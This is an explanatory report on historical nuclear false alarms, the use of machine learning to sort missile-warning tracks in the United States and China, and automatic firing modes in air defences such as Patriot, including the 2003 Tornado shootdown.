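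Even so, the alarm lasted 33 minutes. According to the senators, the Pentagon's duty officer called the threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation far too generous, because NORAD had called the information false nine minutes earlier. The conference also set off new precautions. The president's airborne command post had taxied into position earlier but stayed on the ground, while the Pacific Command's aircraft took off and flew for several hours. If Soviet forces had been watching, these precautions would have given them a new reason to worry.

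NORAD then restored its computers to their 3 June configuration to reproduce the fault, and on 6 June the false numbers returned. Strategic Air Command's display showed about 2,000 missiles, the Pentagon's six and the backup centre's 2,020. *False Missile Alert* (1980), which the Department of Defense sent to Carter, reported that engineers had installed software to catch a repeat of the error, but that it did not immediately recognise this one. Bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD issued its formal denial three and a half minutes after the first false display, but Strategic Air Command took about 13 minutes more to end its alert, even though NORAD had been looking for this fault.

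Investigators traced the error to the way NORAD tested its communication lines. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A 46-cent integrated circuit randomly turned some zeros into twos, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. The circuit was part of the equipment that assembled and sent messages, not the computer that analysed sensor data.

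Podvig points out that this explanation does not quite account for the displays of six and 9,000 missiles. Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. But a contractor's analysis blamed the chip, so the chip remains the most likely cause.

NORAD replaced the zero-filled message with one that reported only the state of the line. It also installed a display of its own outgoing messages, because its officers had been unable to see what the other posts were receiving. Strategic Air Command had required its duty officer to alert the bomber crews at any sign of an attack. Under the new rule, the officer would usually compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews.

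Engineers also added an error check called a cyclic redundancy check. The sender treats the message as a string of binary digits, divides it by a fixed pattern and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division and rejects the message if the remainder differs. If a zero turns into a two, the remainders will almost certainly differ. But the sender has to calculate the remainder before the message reaches the faulty part, or the wrong number will pass the check.

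These changes dealt with the known causes. In 1985 GAO reported that false events had not stopped.

### September 1983: sunlight and five missiles

The Soviet Oko satellites had been in official service for only nine months when they falsely reported an American attack on 26 September 1983. According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), seven were working at the time, all in highly elliptical orbits.

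Such an orbit carries a satellite to about 40,000 kilometres above the northern hemisphere, where it moves slowly and can watch the same region for hours. The Oko satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, near the edge of the Earth's disc. At that angle, a rising missile soon appears against black space instead of bright ground or cloud, which makes its flame easier to see and should reduce false alarms from reflected sunlight.

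The arrangement failed that night, when it was shortly after midnight near Moscow and afternoon over the American missile fields, a few days after the autumn equinox. The usual explanation is that the sun, high clouds and a satellite lined up so that the clouds reflected sunlight straight into the sensor. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting conditions.

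Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' command centre south of Moscow. Intel Today's *On This Day* (2025) quotes him recalling a howling siren and a large red screen with the word "LAUNCH" on it. The computer reported one missile and then more. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022), which draws on a 1999 Washington Post story, gives the total as five. The software raised the warning to "missile attack" and automatically sent it up the chain of command.

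Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. But the crew could also see the picture from the satellite's sensors, which did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the next command centre that he considered the alarm false.

He later gave several reasons besides the missing visual confirmation. An American attack without warning seemed unlikely to him, even though relations were very tense and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. He also thought a real attack would involve more than a handful of missiles. The satellite system was new, and he knew it had given false alarms before.

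The number of missiles was a lucky clue. In November 1979 the American display had shown an attack of about the size expected of a real one, so an officer who judged by the number of missiles would have taken it as confirmation. Petrov's doubts about the system were a more general safeguard, but they depended on its poor record. If it had worked perfectly for ten years, he would have had less reason to question it and more reason to trust the equipment check, which found nothing wrong.

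### January 1995: a rocket with an unread notice

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a Black Brant XII rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It flew towards the North Pole, and its planned height of about 1,500 kilometres brought it into view of the Russian early-warning radar at Olenegorsk, on the Kola peninsula. The radar detected the rocket, and the warning system apparently raised an alarm.

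Norway had given notice of the launch and of the areas where debris might fall. Podvig thinks the notice most likely never reached the radar's operators, and may not have reached the early-warning command centre either. The rocket was also much larger than anything previously launched from Andøya, so it would have looked unfamiliar to crews used to Norwegian research flights. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

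The next day, President Boris Yeltsin said that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal that connects Russia's leaders in a nuclear crisis. The claim made the incident famous, but Podvig doubts it. No knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on the day of the incident, and some evidence suggests that officials demonstrated one to Yeltsin the day after.

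An early report by the Interfax news agency cited a defence ministry source as saying that Russia had shot the rocket down, although Russia had no missile defences in the region. Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later.

### What a better classifier could have caught

A classifier is software that sorts a signal into categories, such as a missile launch or sunlight on a cloud. Better classification would have helped most in the 1983 false alarm.

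| Alarm | Cause | Evidence against the warning | Would a better classifier have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979 | False data inside the system | Satellites and radars detected nothing | Not if it analysed the same test data |
| June 1980 | Broken component | Direct sensor data and inconsistent numbers | Not if it ran before the faulty chip |
| September 1983 | Sensor deceived by nature | Satellite picture and small number of missiles | Probably |
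| January 1995 | Real launch misread | Norway's notice and the flight path | Only with the notice or enough tracking data |

In 1983, software that accounted for the sun's position could have rated a bright spot at that time and place as less likely to be a missile. It could also have checked whether the spot moved and faded like a missile's flame. But its designers would have needed examples of such reflections, and the system had been in official service for only nine months, so it had recorded few autumn afternoons over the United States. A second satellite looking from a different direction would have been a simpler safeguard, because sunlight reflected toward one satellite usually misses the other. The Soviet Union later gained such a view by adding satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above one point on the equator.

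The test data of 1979 would have misled a classifier, because engineers had written the scenario to resemble a Soviet attack. Software that was better at recognising an attack would have assigned a higher probability to this false one. The useful check was to compare the display with data from the satellites and radars. People did this within a minute, and a fairly simple program could have done it in seconds.

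Even a flawless classifier at NORAD would not have prevented the false alarm of June 1980, because a faulty chip changed some of the zeros in NORAD's missile counts to twos after the data had been classified. Software at the receiving end could have caught the error by comparing NORAD's message with the direct sensor data. Strategic Air Command later gave its duty officer a similar instruction.

In 1995, Russian radar correctly detected a large rocket rising from Norway. Tracking software could have predicted that the rocket would not hit Russia, but only after its motors had burned out. A classifier with Norway's advance notice of the launch in its database could have identified the rocket sooner, as could the radar crew if someone had passed the notice on to them.

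The case for automatic cross-checks is therefore stronger than the case for better pattern recognition, but cross-checks also carry a risk. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack if false data had come first. An enemy who knew that software discarded inconsistent warnings might deliberately create inconsistencies before attacking. A program that flags a contradiction and alerts a person is safer than one that silently deletes the warning.

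### How close the alarms came to war

In the popular account of 1983, Petrov prevented a nuclear war. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* says his decision may have prevented one. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became an expert on nuclear command, believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if told of an attack with only a couple of minutes to decide.

Podvig thinks that Petrov acted correctly but that war was extremely unlikely whatever Petrov reported, because Soviet procedure required further steps after an alarm. The warning first had to pass through the command centres of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces to the General Staff, though some alarms went up the chain automatically. The General Staff's duty officer then had to arrange a conference call, probably with the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General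 Staff.

If Soviet leaders took the warning seriously, they could issue a preliminary command. In peacetime the Soviet command system was physically unable to carry a launch order to the missiles. The preliminary command enabled it to do so but did not order a launch. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before the leaders decided whether to launch. A false alarm produces no explosions, so if officials had followed this procedure in 1983, it would have stopped before a launch decision even if Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack.

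The Soviet Union could wait before launching because it planned to retaliate with whatever survived an attack. Launching on warning was also impractical because the country, unlike the United States, had no radars far outside its territory, and its satellites added little time to decide.

Two earlier Soviet alarms support Podvig's view. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran training data to impress a visiting party official, without telling his superiors. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the predicted impact. In March 1979 the system registered the path of an American missile used for calibration as a real attack. Neither alarm led anyone to start the launch procedure.

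Podvig's case is not conclusive, because almost no Soviet documents on these incidents are public and he has to rely mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. The National Security Archive (2019) notes that Soviet nuclear strategy remains largely undocumented, and that Blair thought launch on warning became central to Soviet planning as the warning systems improved. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system made it technically possible to launch before any explosion.

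A preliminary command would itself have been dangerous, because it could have given a reserve command post conditional authority to launch, an arrangement connected with the Perimeter system. Even so, Podvig's account is more persuasive than the popular one, because he explains what would have had to happen between Petrov's report and a launch. The popular account rests mostly on the assumption that Petrov's superiors would have launched.

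The United States was more exposed to a false alarm because by 1979 its war plan included an option to launch land-based missiles before an attack destroyed them. That autumn Odom argued for dropping the option because he thought American sensors and computers were "just not good enough" to establish that an attack on the missiles had begun. The administration kept the option.

Hart and Goldwater nevertheless wrote that the United States had "in no way" come close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980. Starting the bombers' engines protected them from destruction on the ground, but senior leaders would have had to make many more decisions before the bombers could be sent to attack. Brown likewise told Carter that people ensured there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken", though after the three alarms he also called the situation "very serious".

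GAO judged the false alarms more harshly than the senators did. It wrote in a 1981 report that the false messages had "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Neither phrase means that a nuclear launch was close, so GAO and the senators may disagree less than they seem to. Bombers taking off on a false warning would have been a premature reaction, which Moscow could have misread, even if no American leader had considered a launch.

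Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that the outcome depended partly on circumstances. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time, or if there had been a political crisis, officers might have been more nervous and sent bombers into the air. He also thinks that blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape let officials avoid asking why one small fault could alert the bomber force. His objection is fair, because Brown and the senators showed that the safeguards worked on those days but did not show that they would have worked under greater strain.

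Podvig finds people's performance in June 1980 less reassuring than Soviet procedure in 1983. He concludes that a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The American officers had direct sensor data that showed no attack, yet they gave great weight to a screen of random numbers and worked through their checklists for half an hour. He suspects they would have found a polished assessment from an AI system even harder to dismiss, particularly if NORAD could not explain how the software had produced it.

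In the mid-1970s, a technical fault sent an automatic order to about thirty command centres of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces, telling them to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed, while the others recognised the order as an error and ignored the standard procedure. This prevented a needless alert, but the same distrust of automatic orders could have led them to ignore a genuine one. Better equipment would reduce that danger, but it would also make crews less likely to question the rare false order that remained.

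The Soviet practice of waiting for explosions may no longer protect against false alarms. Russia's published 2020 doctrine allows nuclear use after "reliable data" on a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies. The 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other "air and space attack means". Podvig thinks the underlying procedure has probably stayed the same and that the wording may be meant to keep adversaries uncertain. If Russia has moved to launch on warning, an officer in Petrov's position would have far fewer safeguards above him.

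## Machine learning in American and Chinese missile warning

The Americans who now do Stanislav Petrov's job have far more signals to sort than he did. Personnel of the US Space Force, which runs the country's warning satellites, track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event, according to Sodders (2023) in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*. Those figures imply only five or six real events a month, but Hayes cites six to twenty missiles in one quiet shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, so the counts must cover different things. On either count, crews spend much of their time dismissing signals that are not missiles.

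Engineers in the United States and China want machine learning to do part of the work of missile warning. The software learns from labelled examples of past events instead of following rules written by a programmer. It may become very good at recognising a missile because it has many real launches to learn from. Recognising a nuclear attack is a different problem because there are no past examples.

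### From a hot spot to a verdict

An infrared satellite repeatedly scans the same area, and software links bright spots that appear in successive scans into a track. Jet afterburners, sunlight and auroras can all look like the start of a missile's track, so a classifier compares each new track's speed, shape and altitude with those of earlier tracks that people have labelled real or false. A rocket accelerates, climbs and goes dark when its motor burns out, while an afterburner stays low and a patch of sunlit cloud doesn't climb.

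The software scores each track, and its designers set the threshold above which a track counts as a missile. Better software improves the tradeoff between missed missiles and false reports but does not eliminate it.

*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes other uses. Software could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, since their motors differ in brightness and burn time. It could combine satellite, radar and intelligence data faster than analysts can. It could also look for unusual patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest broken equipment. To detect equipment faults, it would have to monitor the communications lines too, because the faulty chip of 1980 corrupted messages while the sensors were working normally.

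### How American crews assess a report

The 2011 Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analysed describes the warning system the software would join. Its procedures are most detailed for theatre warning, which covers shorter-range missiles aimed at American forces and allies abroad. Ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan received data straight from the satellites, which saved time.

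A crew that detects a launch opens a telephone conference called First Detect First Report. The crew tells everyone to stand by, then says whether there was one launch or several, names the nearest country and, where local rules require it, lists the areas at risk. The Missile Warning Center hears the report at the same time as the forces under threat. Its staff must determine whether the data are real and pass on a "worst case" while pointing out anything they know to be false. If a participant doesn't answer the roll call, the crew says "Nothing Heard" and moves on.

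The first report therefore goes out before anyone has finished checking it. This makes theatre warning faster, and the instruction sets out how to handle the resulting errors. A crew that reports a nonexistent missile must immediately send a cancellation and reopen the conference. A crew that reports one missile under two track numbers must cancel the duplicate. If the equipment keeps producing errors, the crew can disconnect it from the network.

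The instruction calls missing a missile a "mission failure" but reporting a nonexistent one only a "false report", so crews will reasonably conclude that they should report when in doubt. Cancelling a false warning lets troops leave their shelters, but it would not bring back a missile fired in the meantime.

For attacks on North America, the instruction requires "unambiguous" warning. Hayes objects that real information is usually degraded, and that a system designed to assume otherwise is likely to be "misleading if not delusional". The instruction does, however, rate infrared satellite and radar coverage of each threat area separately. Green means at least 75% coverage, yellow at least 25%, and red anything less. If a satellite warns of an attack and radar detects nothing, officers can therefore tell whether the radar result is evidence against the warning or only reflects a gap in coverage,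 although even a green rating may leave a quarter of the area unwatched.

Theatre and homeland warning use the same satellites and some of the same ground equipment. Hayes worries that an error in one region could now spread through a centralised system within minutes, whereas the looser regional commands of the 1980s would have slowed it. South Korea and Japan hosted two of the four overseas stations, so a false report during a crisis in Korea or the Taiwan Strait would enter the network close to the crisis.

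Some of the equipment in the instruction is no longer in use. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reported that the service had retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites, which sent data to those overseas stations. Hayes also guesses that the "walkers" in the instruction are officers who carry information between consoles, and that AI may take over some of their work. The word more likely means something the satellites detect, because Sodders lists walkers next to missiles among the events that add to the number of tracks.

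### American software in service and on order

Northrop Grumman's track-sorting software, False Track Reduction Using Machine Learning, is the best-documented American attempt to apply machine learning to missile warning. Its designers meant it for the Space-Based Infrared System, the satellites that succeeded the Defense Support Program. It began as the winning entry in a 2022 Space Force ideas competition, which provided $3 million of its $5.4 million budget.

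In a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the method cut false tracks by 80% without discarding any real event, according to Sodders. Northrop Grumman claims a 70% cut in *Ground Systems*, an undated company page. The difference matters little because either cut would leave many false tracks. If there are 1,200 false tracks for each real one, an 80% cut still leaves 240.

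The claim that the software discarded no real tracks is more important, and its strength depends on how many the study included. If real tracks were as rare in the study as in Sodders's figure for daily operations, there were only about 83. A program that misses none of 83 could still have a true miss rate of up to about 3.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The team may have included many more, which would make the result much stronger. Either way, the real tracks would have been tests, space launches and missiles from regional wars, since nobody has recorded a massed nuclear attack.

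The two published descriptions also differ on what happens to a track that the software rejects. Sodders writes that the aim is to show operators fewer false events. John Stengel, a Northrop director, says in Defense News' *Northrop harnesses machine learning to aid Space Force missile parsing* (2024) that the system would still show the operator a doubtful track and leave the decision to a person. Both could be true if the software hides the obvious clutter and flags the rest, but then no person would review the hidden tracks, even if policy leaves the final decision to a person.

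The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by early 2025, but it is unclear whether it did. In November 2026, Agahi still described it as software that Northrop was developing in 2024 and that could help "if successful".

The service has meanwhile changed the underlying system. Space Operations Command announced that a squadron at Buckley had accepted new data-processing software on 23 September 2025. The software is part of a programme called FORGE, which will handle the existing infrared satellites and new ones in several kinds of orbit. In the announcement, the command promised greater accuracy, faster processing and more automation but didn't mention machine learning. FORGE may have absorbed Northrop's tool, replaced it or left it on the old system.

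A more ambitious project was still a request for proposals in September 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, wanted a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine" to combine live video, satellite images, radar and classified intelligence reports. It wanted the software partly because existing tools struggle to separate objects flying close together, according to Peck's *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026). The software should show results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably two. Saving three seconds could matter to an interceptor crew but would make little difference to a president who has twenty minutes.

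The request is for alerts with confidence scores, and for software that can work with an analyst in the loop, with a human on the loop or fully automatically. It doesn't propose automatic nuclear retaliation, and Peck discusses the project mainly as an aid to missile defence. The Pentagon will have to decide later where to allow each mode.

ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) adds that the tools must work with degraded data, which is sensible given Hayes's complaint. Companies are to demonstrate them in an unclassified test environment, probably without the most sensitive missile signatures. A successful prototype could lead to a production contract without another competition. A good demonstration would show that the software can handle the data, but it would be much weaker evidence of how the software performs against a real adversary.

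| American system | Status | Machine learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Space-Based Infrared System and ground radars | in service | partly automated; learning software not confirmed |
| FORGE data processing | in service since September 2025 | not mentioned in the announcement |
| False Track Reduction | planned for early 2025, use unconfirmed | yes |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | proposals due 24 September 2026 | yes |

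### Why most alarms are false

A warning system can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are so rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. The system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. When an officer sees an alarm, the chance that it is real is about 1%.

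Bayes' rule gives the answer. It multiplies the odds of an attack before the alarm by how much likelier an alarm is when there is an attack than when there isn't:

1/1,000,000 × (0.99 ÷ 0.0001) = 0.0099, or about 1 to 100

In 100 million days there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would catch 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

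| Case | Real alarms in 100 million days | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 99 | 10,000 | about 1% |
| False alarms cut tenfold | 99 | 1,000 | about 9% |
| Crisis, with a daily attack chance of 1 in 1,000 | 99,000 | 9,990 | about 91% |
| Two independent sensors must agree | 98 | 1 | about 99% |
| Two sensors, plus a shared fault once in 100,000 days | 98 | 1,001 | about 9% |

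Even if engineers managed to cut false alarms tenfold, nine in ten of the remaining alarms would still be false. Requiring a second sensor to confirm each alarm would reduce false alarms far more. If each sensor gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, and the causes are unrelated, both will do so on the same day only once in 100 million days. However, the system would miss two attacks in a hundred instead of one.

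A single fault shared by both sensors removes nearly all of that benefit. In the last row, the shared fault occurs ten times less often than a false alarm from either sensor, but it makes the sensors falsely agree a thousand times more often than chance does. The fault could be a corrupted message, a test scenario on a live network or an error in a program that processes data from both sensors. Software that combines two sensors may therefore restore the vulnerability to a single fault that the second sensor was meant to remove.

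The crisis row is the most worrying because the sensors are as good as before, and the alarm has become believable only because somebody thinks war is more likely. If that person is wrong and the true daily chance is 1 in 100,000, the alarm is real about 9% of the time, not 91%. False alarms may also become more common in a crisis, when more missiles are flying and crews release reports with fewer checks. If they became ten times as common, the 91% would fall to about 50%.

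### China's early-warning counterstrike

China is building the ability to launch on warning, which its strategists call an early warning counterstrike. According to the Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power, cited by the Jamestown Foundation, China supports this with infrared satellites and several large phased-array radars that detect intercontinental missiles.

China therefore has the two kinds of sensor that dual phenomenology requires. But the Jamestown Foundation thinks China probably has no firm rule that both must detect an attack before a retaliatory launch. It bases this partly on the emphasis on speed in Chinese military writing. The 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a Chinese military textbook, treats rapid response and land-based missiles on high alert as important to the nuclear force, and contains very little about false alarms. More recently, the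 director of a Rocket Force research office won praise for eliminating security measures that slowed command and control.

The rule uses up much of the warning time because the Earth's curvature delays radar detection. A missile on an efficient 10,000-kilometre path takes about half an hour to arrive. A radar beside the target cannot detect the missile until it is some 3,600 kilometres away, about eleven minutes before impact. If a satellite reports the launch two minutes after liftoff, waiting for that radar takes roughly 17 of the remaining 28 minutes. Radars placed well forward of the target would shorten the wait but not remove it.

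Chinese researchers seem more worried about false negatives, or missed attacks, than about false alarms. A 2018 analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists covered 904 Chinese-language technical writings on AI, in which researchers mainly looked for ways to avoid false negatives. American military analysts were less preoccupied with them. The Chinese emphasis makes sense because China long kept a small nuclear force, and one undetected attack might have destroyed much of it.

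When Chinese experts do address false alarms, they mostly propose technical remedies. Researchers linked to the Air Force Early Warning Academy have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. Three other experts proposed combining several scans of the same object. Their software predicts where a moving object should appear next and searches a small area around that point. If random noise had a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in that area on each scan, the chance of it appearing there on three consecutive scans would be 1 in a million. This method works against random noise, but a persistent false signal, such as the same reflection in scan after scan, could pass every time.

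Other Chinese work tries to fuse data from several sensors. One group at a missile test complex in Xinjiang designed a system that does this to recognise ballistic missiles faster and more automatically. With fusion, errors in one sensor matter less and the system can keep working if one fails. But a commander who receives only "missile, 98%" can't tell whether a satellite and a radar both detected a missile, or whether a very strong signal from one outweighed the lack of one from the other.

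The Jamestown Foundation suggests an arrangement that would keep some of the benefit. Separate algorithms could assess the data from each type of sensor, and the combined result could be only advisory. Operators would then see two assessments before the combined one. To keep those assessments independent, the algorithms should also have different designs and training data, since otherwise both could make the same error.

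The evidence that China lacks a two-sensor rule is only suggestive. It comes largely from what Chinese authors choose to publish, and an army is unlikely to publish its rules for nuclear release in an engineering journal. American engineers are also keen on sensor fusion, as the Defense Innovation Unit's request shows, even though the United States has a two-sensor rule. The Jamestown Foundation itself says that China's practice is difficult to judge with high confidence.

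China seems unlikely to automate retaliation. In 2021 an expert writing in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to warn against it. In 2024 Xi Jinping agreed with Joe Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither is proof, since one article is not policy and outsiders cannot verify the agreement. Still, both fit the research, which aims to give commanders a faster and more confident warning but leaves the decision to them. The risk is then that a leader orders a launch because a false warning looks certain.

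This system is poorly suited to detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft, which give off little heat and can change course. Chinese military authors mostly treat detecting them as a task for air defence, not as a trigger for nuclear retaliation. But a Chinese expert wrote in Global Times in 2022 that nobody can tell a nuclear Tomahawk cruise missile from a conventional one after launch, and that this might force countries to consider using nuclear weapons first. In a war over Taiwan, with many conventional missiles in the air, better detection would not show whether any of them were nuclear.

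### Launches are common and attacks are not

Stengel gives the best practical argument for machine learning. Better sensors pick up fainter signals, so they also produce more false tracks, and people can't keep up. A crew that has dismissed a thousand false tracks may dismiss the next track out of habit. Software that removes obvious clutter would give the crew more attention for the few tracks that need it. The software would only have to distinguish missiles from clutter such as clouds.

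Even this narrower task becomes harder when the satellites or missiles change. Northrop's program was trained on records from one satellite system, and the Space Force is preparing to add satellites in other orbits, which will observe the same rocket from different distances and angles. Stengel says that when a country produces a new weapon, engineers have to add it to the training scenarios. The weapon might first be used on the first night of a war, before they have done so, and the software may then treat it as clutter or mistake it for a familiar missile.

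Engineers can fill some of the gap by simulating thousands of attacks that vary in the number of missiles, their paths and which sensors fail. But the software learns what its designers think an attack looks like, and a real enemy would have good reason to do something the designers hadn't thought of.

Spoofing, the deliberate feeding of false signals to a sensor or program, makes this worse because an enemy can study the software as well as give it unfamiliar data. Countries know that foreign satellites watch their missile tests, and each test adds an example to another country's training data. A country could test for years with one flight profile and save another for war. Researchers have also shown that small, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a classifier misclassify it. Doing the same to a satellite's view of a rocket would be far harder, but an attacker would only need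 to push a real missile's score below the cut-off.

Fooling the sensors from outside would be difficult. An attacker would have to produce something as hot as a rocket's exhaust, move it like a rocket and then give the radars a matching object to track. An intruder who broke into the network and inserted false data would not have to do any of this. If the satellite and radar data pass through one program, the intruder may need to corrupt only that program. Keeping the raw satellite and radar data on separate lines would let an officer compare them with the program's output, as American officers did in 1979.

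A confidence score can also be wrong when no enemy has interfered. Suppose engineers train a classifier on equal numbers of real and false tracks, and it gives a track a score of 99%, or odds of 99 to 1. If false tracks outnumber real ones by 1,200 to 1 in service, the true odds are 99 to 1,200, and the track is real about 8% of the time. Engineers can correct for this because they know roughly how many false tracks there are. Nobody knows the daily chance of a nuclear attack, so there is no sound way to make the same correction to a score for "this is an attack", and a score of 99% would rest on a guess even though it looked like a measurement.

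Agahi points out that AI may detect launches well yet lack the political and military context needed to judge whether one is a threat. Feeding it diplomatic and intelligence reports, as the Defense Innovation Unit's plan might allow, would supply some of that context. But the software could then raise its threat score because relations are bad, and an officer who reads the score as pure sensor evidence could raise the estimate again for the same reason. It would be safer to display what the sensors detected separately from any judgment about how likely war is. Officers could then debate that judgment, although they may accept the machine's number anyway because of automation bias, which experimenters have measured.

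Commanders also might not use the minutes saved to check a warning. Some Chinese analysts expect AI to give decision-makers more time. But the officer who removed security measures was praised for making the system faster, which suggests that his superiors would use extra minutes to respond sooner. American officials value speed too. Anita McCorvey, who led the team behind the track-sorting idea, said that data must be processed "in the blink of an eye" and that operators should be left with only the final decision.

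She was talking about warning people under fire, where speed plainly saves lives. For nuclear retaliation, a government could require that the minutes gained by software be used for checking, for instance by forbidding any launch recommendation until a radar has had time to confirm the satellite's report. The United States would give up little by adopting such a rule for a missile with thirty minutes to fly, but India and Pakistan have too little time for it.

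## Air defences that fire automatically

Some air-defence batteries can already fire without anyone approving the shot. The American Patriot has had an automatic mode since it entered service in 1984, and crews first used the system in combat against Iraqi missiles in 1991. Interception has the strongest case for automation among the jobs proposed for machines, because a crew may have only seconds to act and firing an interceptor unnecessarily seldom starts a war. But Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and in 2020 an Iranian crew with a much less automated launcher shot down an airliner.

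### From radar track to interceptor

Patriot and Iron Dome, the Israeli system that protects towns from short-range rockets, follow much the same steps.

| Step | What the software does | What the crew can do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Turns radar echoes into a track | Set the sensitivity |
| Classify | Compares the track's speed, height and path with stored criteria | Question the result or ask headquarters |
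| Predict | Calculates where a ballistic object will land | Choose in advance which places to defend |
| Assign | Picks a launcher and an interceptor | Keep launchers on standby |
| Fire | Waits for approval or fires, depending on the mode | Approve or stop the shot |
| Guide | Steers the interceptor | Abort it in flight |

Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for the US Army on and off since the late 1970s, describes its two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the software does the preparatory work but cannot fire until an operator approves. In automatic mode, the software fires unless the operator stops it. Hawley's main complaint is that automatic mode is nearly all or nothing, because it gives a crew few ways to delegate some decisions and keep others.

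Iron Dome predicts where rockets will land and ignores those headed for open ground, as Ahronheim (2018) explains in *IDF says Iron Dome launch in response to gunfire not a malfunction*. This saves interceptors, which cost about $50,000 each. The prediction works only for objects in free fall, so a crew has to judge an aircraft or a cruise missile by what it seems to be.

Short missile flight times make it attractive to let air defences fire automatically. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give flight times of three to four minutes for Iraq's Al Samoud missile and six to seven for its Al Hussein. A battery has to fire well before the missile lands, and several missiles may arrive together. If a crew needed 15 seconds to check each track, checking 12 simultaneous missiles would take three minutes. Hawley, who is otherwise wary of automatic mode, accepts that people approving each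 shot could not cope with such an attack.

The army took Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system it briefly deployed in the 1970s to stop Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard would have fired only after a nuclear war had begun, and at altitudes with few friendly aircraft, whereas Patriot operates lower, where friendly aircraft fly. Hawley calls Patriot's software "brittle", meaning it is unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The army originally told crews not to use automatic mode, but changed its practice after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War.

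### Comparing the two mistakes

The MIT slides also give a rough version of the argument for firing quickly. A missile that gets through might kill thousands of people, while an interceptor fired in error might bring down a friendly aircraft and kill fewer than ten.

A simple formula turns this into a threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the target is a real missile, *L* the number of lives an interceptor would save if it is, and *C* the number it would take if it is not. Firing saves more lives than it costs, on average, when

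p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C ÷ (C + L)

If a missile that gets through would kill 1,000 people and mistakenly shooting down an aircraft would kill 10, a crew trying to minimise expected deaths should fire at anything with more than about a 1% chance of being a missile. If the target might instead be an airliner with 176 people aboard, the threshold rises to about 15%.

The formula fits nuclear retaliation much less well. An interceptor protects the people beneath the incoming missile, whereas a retaliatory missile usually arrives too late to help them. It may deter an attack or destroy weapons the enemy has not yet used, but if the warning was false, it kills an enormous number of people and invites a real attack. A military can therefore reasonably accept an error rate in interceptors that would be intolerable in retaliatory missiles.

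The formula assumes that the interceptor will hit and that the crew must choose now. But a crew can often wait a few seconds for better evidence, and waiting would probably have saved two lives over Kuwait in 2003.

### Patriot in the Iraq war, 2003

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado jet as it began descending to an air base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and had shown it flying straight at the battery.

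The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how this happened. The software classified tracks partly by their flight profile and partly by whether they answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio challenge to which equipment on an aircraft replies automatically. The profile criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those that Iraq was likely to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet.

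The Tornado should have answered the encrypted IFF challenge, but its equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the codes the battery needed to check it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew talked to headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

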